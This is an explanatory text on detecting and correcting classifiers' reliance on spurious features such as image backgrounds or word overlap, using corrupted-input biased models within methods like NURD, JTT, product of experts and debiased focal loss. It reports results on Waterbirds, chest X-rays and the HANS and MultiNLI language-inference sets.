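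If only the new classifier scores high, the artefact control helps to choose between the two explanations. A large drop in the fixed model's score from the control alone suggests that unfamiliarity is much of the problem. Either way, the data contain a clue that another classifier could learn to use, so a low score from the fixed model doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

Two low scores don't rule out a shortcut, because the corruption may have destroyed the nuisance along with the shape or word meaning. In that case, the tester should try a corruption that would preserve the suspected nuisance.

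The original classifier should rarely score high on corrupted inputs when the new one scores low, because a network of the same design could in principle learn whatever the original does. When this happens, the new classifier may have had too little data, unsuitable training settings, or less pretraining than the original. The remedy is to start the new classifier from the original's weights and continue training on corrupted inputs. It then begins with the original's accuracy on those inputs, and if that accuracy falls on held-out inputs, the training procedure is the cause.

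## Using a corrupted-input classifier to correct another model

A classifier trained on finely shuffled bird photographs can use little except the background. If it confidently gives a training photograph the right label, the background was probably enough, and another network could learn to label that photograph without using the bird. If it gives the wrong label, the background is misleading and a network has to use the bird. When developers train the classifier they want, the *main model*, they can give less influence to the examples that the corrupted-input classifier, called the *biased model*, labels confidently and correctly.

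Puli and colleagues used corrupted-input classifiers as the biased models in four existing correction methods. Three of these methods normally build the biased model from a record of the nuisance, such as a background label for every photograph. The fourth normally uses an ordinarily trained network, on the assumption that the network's mistakes come from relying on the nuisance. Using corrupted inputs removes the need for the record or the assumption, but it requires knowing which features carry meaning.

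### Why the training data alone are not enough

Some extra knowledge is necessary. Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings in which a good classifier would be right 90% of the time in every setting, but the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than guessing in another.

The proof uses inputs made of two numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is also 1 or −1, with equal probability. The semantic number equals the label 90% of the time in every setting. The nuisance number equals the label with probability ρ, which varies between settings. In family A the semantic number comes first, and in family B it comes second.

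If ρ is 0.9 in the training data, both numbers match the label 90% of the time. The two families then produce the same data, so no amount of it can show which number is the semantic one. The table shows what happens to two simple rules when ρ changes.

| Rule | Training data | Family A, ρ = 0 | Family A, ρ = 1 | Family B, ρ = 0 | Family B, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the first number | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
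| Answer with the second number | 90% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Puli and colleagues check all 16 possible rules for two such numbers and find that only "answer with the first number" beats 50% accuracy in both extreme settings of family A. That rule is always wrong in family B when ρ is 0, so no rule beats guessing in every setting of both families.

This is a worst-case result, so a method can still work well on a particular dataset. But its success depends on an assumption about the dataset that the training examples can't confirm. Here, if a developer knew that the first number carries the meaning, they could mask it, train a biased model on the second number, and use that model to correct the main one.

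### Reweighting the training examples

NURD (nuisance-randomised distillation) is the method of Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. It aims to train the main model as if the nuisance and the label were unrelated. The version that uses weights has three steps:

1. Train a biased model to estimate p(y | z), the probability of the label given the nuisance. With a corruption, estimate p(y | T(x)) from the corrupted input instead.
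2. Give each training example the weight p(y) / p(y | z), where p(y) is the overall frequency of its label.
3. Train the main model on the uncorrupted examples, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and 90% of each appear on the matching background.

| Bird and background | Images | p(y \| z) | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
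| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.9 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |

A rule based on the background is right for 90% of the images before weighting. Weighting makes all four groups count equally, so the same rule is then right half the time and the main model gains nothing by learning it.

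The correction fails if the biased model can also recognize the bird. If that model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 in all four groups, every image gets a weight of about 0.53 and the 90% correlation remains. Puli and colleagues tested this by training the biased model on uncorrupted photographs. The corrected network scored below 70% on a test set where plain training scored 68.0%.

The original NURD has a further step, distillation, for features that mix the label and the nuisance. If one input is y − z plus noise, weighting makes z unrelated to y, but that input still depends on both, and its relation to the label changes when z does. Distillation is therefore used to find a representation of the input that predicts the label equally well with or without z. Puli and colleagues drop this constraint when they use corruptions, because the corrupted image contains no information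 that the full image lacks. The same is true of the nuisance itself only if it is fully visible in the image, which is a reasonable assumption for a lake behind a bird but less certain for the effects of a scanner.

### How accurate the biased model must be

A real corruption loses some of the nuisance and keeps some of the meaning, so its weights are only approximately right. Proposition 1 limits the resulting error. Write p⊥ for the ideal weighted data, in which the nuisance and label are unrelated, and p_T for the data weighted with the corrupted input. Define m and ε by

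E[ 1 / p(y | T(x))² ] ≤ m²

E[ ( p(y | T(x)) − p(y | z) )² ] = ε²

where E is an average over the ideal data and the randomness of the corruption. Then

‖p⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ mε

The left side adds up the differences between the two distributions over all labels and inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 2. On the right, ε measures how far the biased model's probabilities are from those of a model that knows the nuisance, and m is large if the biased model sometimes gives the correct label a very low probability.

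The product arises because the weights divide by these probabilities. The difference between two weights is proportional to

1/p(y | z) − 1/p(y | T) = ( p(y | T) − p(y | z) ) / ( p(y | z) p(y | T) )

The numerator contributes ε and the factor 1/p(y | T) contributes m, so the average of their product is at most mε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the corruption removes all the meaning and keeps all the information the nuisance carries about the label, both models give the same probabilities, so ε is 0 and the weighted data are exactly right.

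Suppose the corrupted images of the same 1,000 birds show the true background in seven cases out of eight and the wrong one otherwise. The best biased model is right 80% of the time, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for images it classifies correctly and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for those it gets wrong. On average, the matching groups count as 387 images each and the other groups as 113 each, so the background still agrees with the label in 77% of the weighted data. With m about 3.6 and ε about 0.26, the bound is 0.96, while the actual distance is 0.55.

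The bound becomes useless when the biased model is very confident. If the model gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on half of the ideal data, m would be at least 70, and ε would have to be below 0.03 for the bound to be informative. Proposition 1 explains what a good corruption must achieve, but a developer without a record of the nuisance can't measure ε and so can't use the proposition to check a given corruption.

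### Upweighting the biased model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler method, JTT:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but stop early. This is the *identification model*.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train the main model on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once.

On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 passes through the data for the identification model and λ = 100. With these settings, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background) was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for plain training. A method that used the background label of every training image reached 91.4%.

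Waterbirds on land, where the background is misleading, made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the errors. However, about half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where background and label agree. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed these because waterbirds are rare in the data. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between labels.

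JTT also assumes that the identification model doesn't use the bird, but an ordinarily trained network does. Some of its errors will be on images where the bird is hard to recognise, and repeating those images 100 times distorts the relation between birds and labels. Puli and colleagues therefore train the identification model on corrupted images and collect the examples whose corrupted versions it misclassifies.

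Corrupting the input should help most when the nuisance, here the background, is a weak clue to the label, because an ordinary network then relies more on the bird. On a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the label only 75% of the time, standard JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%, barely above the 76.1% from plain training. JTT reached 84.6% with shuffled patches and 85.2% with a central mask.

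### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

The other two methods come from work on language. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train the biased and main models at the same time and discard the biased one afterwards. They also prevent the biased model's training from changing any parts the two models share, so that the main model doesn't learn the nuisance through them.

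In a *product of experts*, the two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied together and rescaled to add up to 1:

p_C(y) = p_B(y) p_M(y) / Σ_k p_B(k) p_M(k)

B stands for the biased model, M for the main model and C for the combination. The main model's training loss is −log p_C for the correct label. If the biased model already gives that label a high probability, the loss is low and the main model changes little. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) traces the technique to Hinton, who proposed it in 2000 for training groups of specialised models.

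Without the division, the logarithm of the product splits into log p_B + log p_M, and the biased model has no effect on how the main model learns. An appendix formula in Puli and colleagues omits the division, probably by mistake, since they say they followed Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' training procedure.

*Debiased focal loss* instead multiplies the main model's usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the biased model becomes more confident in the correct label:

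loss = −(1 − p_B(y))^γ log p_M(y)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. The table shows both methods for an inference example with three labels, while the main model still gives each label a probability of 1/3. "Push" is how strongly the loss drives up the main model's score for the correct label. In ordinary training, the push would be 0.67.

| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Push, product of experts | Push, debiased focal loss |
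|---|---|---|
| 0.8, for example a contradiction that contains "nobody" | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.33, no useful clue | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, a misleading clue | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Debiased focal loss can overcorrect. With γ = 1, it gives the matching and mismatching images in the 1,000-bird example equal total weight, as NURD does. With γ = 2, each matching group has a total weight of 4.5 and each mismatching group has 40.5, so the background agrees with the label in only 10% of the weighted data.

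Debiased focal loss raised InferSent's accuracy from 68.9% to 73.1% on hard SNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but lowered it from 84.2% to 73.5% on the full test set. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard examples and lost only about 1 point on the full test set.

### Results on birds and X-rays

Puli and colleagues' 2024 results came from networks that were already several years old. For NURD on Waterbirds, they trained a ResNet-18 on 3,020 images from the subsample with equal numbers of both labels. That subsample's test set reverses the relation between bird and background. For JTT, they trained a ResNet-50 on the original training set and measured worst-group accuracy.

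The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from the MIMIC collection and 90% of the healthy ones came from CheXpert. The test set reversed this. NURD was originally tested on pneumonia, but Puli and colleagues switched to enlarged hearts because pneumonia detection worked poorly even when the hospital was known. The NURD figures are averages over ten runs.

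| How the biased model was built | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, X-rays | JTT, Waterbirds (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% | – |
| Patch shuffling | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Region masking | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Frequency filtering | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Intensity filtering | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
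| Uncorrupted images | Below 70% | – | 86.5% |
| No correction | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

On Waterbirds, correcting a model with shuffling or masking worked as well as correcting it with known backgrounds, within a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Overcorrection probably didn't inflate the scores, although a reversed test set could reward a network that had learned to associate water with landbirds. A classifier trained on the balanced version of the data, where the background doesn't help, scored 86%, so one would expect about 87% from the birds alone.

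On X-rays, correction using the best corruption scored 3 points lower than correction using the known hospital, with standard errors of 0.3. Random crops did worse than no correction. Many crops would contain the heart, so the biased model could learn the feature that the main model needs.

In the JTT column, the filters added less than 1 point to the 86.5% that standard JTT already reached. Shuffling gave steadier gains, reaching 88.9% to 89.3% at all four patch sizes.

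With patches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels, NURD scored 85.6%, 86.9%, 82.5% and 84.9%, so removing more of the bird did not consistently improve the correction. Shuffled 56-pixel patches still reveal a good deal about the bird, yet they worked about as well as the smallest ones. Part of the gain over uncorrupted images may come from reduced memorisation, since a biased model that has memorised its training set would give every image nearly the same weight. Random shuffling makes individual photographs harder to memorise, but so do random crops, which helped much less.

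### Why Gaussian noise worked on Waterbirds

Noise isn't chosen to suit the task, so its 82.0% on Waterbirds needs explaining. That figure is uncertain because Puli and colleagues' full results list 78.0% for noise with a variance of 1 and 83.9% for a variance of 4, but no 82.0%. Either way, noise recovered much of what plain training had lost.

Their explanation is that water or forest fills most of the photograph, while the bird occupies a few neighbouring patches. Noise averages out over large areas, so it hides the bird's parts much better than it hides the background. This makes noise a rough semantic corruption for this dataset.

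This explanation is plausible. If it is correct, noise should also help less when the nuisance is fine detail. On X-rays, where scanner marks are often subtle, noise improved on plain training by less than 4 points.

Noise made JTT perform worse. Worst-group accuracy was 71.0% at one noise level and 0.0% at the other three, where the network misclassified every image in at least one group. Perhaps the identification model classified nearly every noisy image as a landbird. JTT would then have repeated nearly all the waterbirds 100 times, and the main model would have learned to predict "waterbird" for almost every image.

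### HANS and negation words

HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis closely resembles part of the premise, although it often doesn't follow. It targets three shortcuts:

- **Word overlap.** "The dog chased the cat" doesn't entail "The cat chased the dog", though the words are the same.
- **Copied runs of words.** "The man with the dog slept" contains "the dog slept" but doesn't entail it.
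- **Copied clauses.** "If the dog barked, the man woke" contains the clause "the dog barked" but doesn't entail it.

A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences look alike will fail on such pairs. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on the 30,000 HANS examples. The table gives averages over four runs.

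| How the biased model was built | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcuts | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| Words shuffled (n = 1) | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| 2-grams shuffled | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| 3-grams shuffled | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| 4-grams shuffled | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Premise masked | 64.5% | 65.2% |

Plain training scored 63.6%. Shuffling beat premise masking because all three shortcuts depend on comparing the two sentences, which a biased model can't do if it isn't given the premise. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had seen the same problem with a hypothesis-only biased model, where their BERT scored 60.4% and 60.6% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% from plain training. In Puli and colleagues' results, the advantage of 3-grams over masking is fairly clear with debiased focal loss, but with the product of experts it is small compared with the variation between runs.

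The 66.7% for 3-grams doesn't show that shuffling is better than knowing the shortcuts. The figures for known shortcuts come from runs by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which started from a lower baseline. The product of experts gained 4.4 points in those runs, compared with 3.1 for 3-grams. Puli and colleagues also chose n using 1,000 HANS examples, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept γ at 2. When they did tune γ, on the test set itself, debiased focal loss with known shortcuts reached 72.0%.

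In the JTT experiments on MultiNLI, the nuisance was instead the negation words in the hypothesis, which premise masking keeps. Worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with plain training, 71.3% with standard JTT, 72.1% with the premise masked and 74.3% with single words shuffled. But Liu and colleagues had reported 72.6% for standard JTT with the same settings, and Puli and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation. Premise masking and shuffling 2-grams or 3-grams all gave less than 72.6%, so only shuffling single words or 4-grams (73.4%) suggests a real improvement.

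### Knowledge hidden in the validation data

Developers choose the settings for all these methods, such as the patch size, λ and when to stop training, by measuring accuracy on a separate validation set. If the backgrounds in that set are as skewed as those in the training set, the settings that score best will be ones that let the network use the background.

Puli and colleagues avoided this with validation data that contained information about the nuisance. For JTT, they used the background label of every validation image. For NURD, they weighted the validation data so that nuisance and label were unrelated, and for the HANS experiments they used examples built so that the shortcuts fail. The corruptions therefore remove the need to record the nuisance in the training data, but in these experiments someone still had to know what it was.

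This knowledge makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour correlates with gender, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The labelled validation set can be small, however. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

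Corruption strength matters a great deal for the intensity filter and less for shuffling and masking, which improved on plain training at every size tested. On X-rays, NURD's accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 71.0% across the filter's four thresholds, and two of the thresholds did worse than no correction. A developer without suitable validation data could easily have picked one of those two.

### When the correction removes something useful

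The correction methods treat everything the biased model uses as a nuisance. Suppose a small beak, which is still visible after shuffling, indicates a landbird 90% of the time in every setting. If the biased model relied on beaks, the table of 1,000 birds would have the same weights, with "small beak" in place of "land". NURD would make beaks unrelated to the label in the weighted data, and the main model would learn to ignore a useful feature.

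Puli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it did little harm in their experiments, since the corrected models came close to those built with known nuisances. The results were less reassuring in an additional test of the MultiNLI models on sentence pairs that people had edited to change the label. BERT averaged 68.8% with plain training, 65.5% when corrected with debiased focal loss and shuffled 3-grams, and 68.4% when corrected with the product of experts and the same corruption. The strong weighting in debiased focal loss may have suppressed word meanings needed to classify the edited pairs.

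Destroying too much of the input is usually safer than destroying too little. If a corruption removes everything, the biased model can only output how common each label is, so NURD's weights all equal 1. The main model is then trained as if there were no reweighting, which leaves it uncorrected but no worse than before.

A corruption can also remove only the nuisance. Shuffling would do this to the handwritten digits framed by coloured squares, where the colours depend on position, so Puli and colleagues masked the central digit instead. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time, and the colours are random in the test set. NURD scored 71.1% with a 14-pixel mask and 70.3% with a 28-pixel mask, close to the limit set by the digit, whereas plain training scored 51.7%.

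### Shuffled images as negative examples

A developer can also use corrupted images without a separate biased model, by training the main model not to recognise them. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *negative augmentation*. Unlike ordinary augmentation, which preserves an image's meaning and keeps its label, negative augmentation destroys the meaning and trains the network not to predict the original label.

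The idea for this correction came from a vision transformer trained only on shuffled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it scored 79.1%, just 5 points below a transformer trained normally. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, it scored 17 points below the normal transformer. The features that survive shuffling are therefore useful on familiar images but unreliable elsewhere.

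Their method adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on normal images + λ × loss on corrupted images

One version of the second term, *uniform*, trains the network to give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K on a corrupted image. The other pushes the network's predictions for an image and its corrupted copy as far apart as possible. The corruptions were patch shuffling, patch rotation and *infilling*, which covers the centre of the image with patches from its border.

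The table shows their results for rotated patches with the uniform version, using a transformer trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images.

| Test images | Normal training | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other damage) | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 6.7% | 7.0% |

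The gains are small, but accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall. One reason to expect small gains is that a network can minimize the uniform loss by learning to detect the cuts between patches and giving every class equal probability whenever it finds them. It could still use texture in ordinary photographs. RoBERTa probably did something similar when Sinha and colleagues trained it to be uncertain about shuffled sentences. The improvements on damaged and artistic images suggest that the training also slightly changed how the transformer handles intact images.

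Qin and colleagues also assume that the surviving features mean nothing to people, because they found most of the altered images unrecognisable. But volunteers in Burgert and colleagues' study kept about three quarters of their accuracy when photographs were cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled. With patches that large, training a network not to classify shuffled images would penalise it for using features that people also use.
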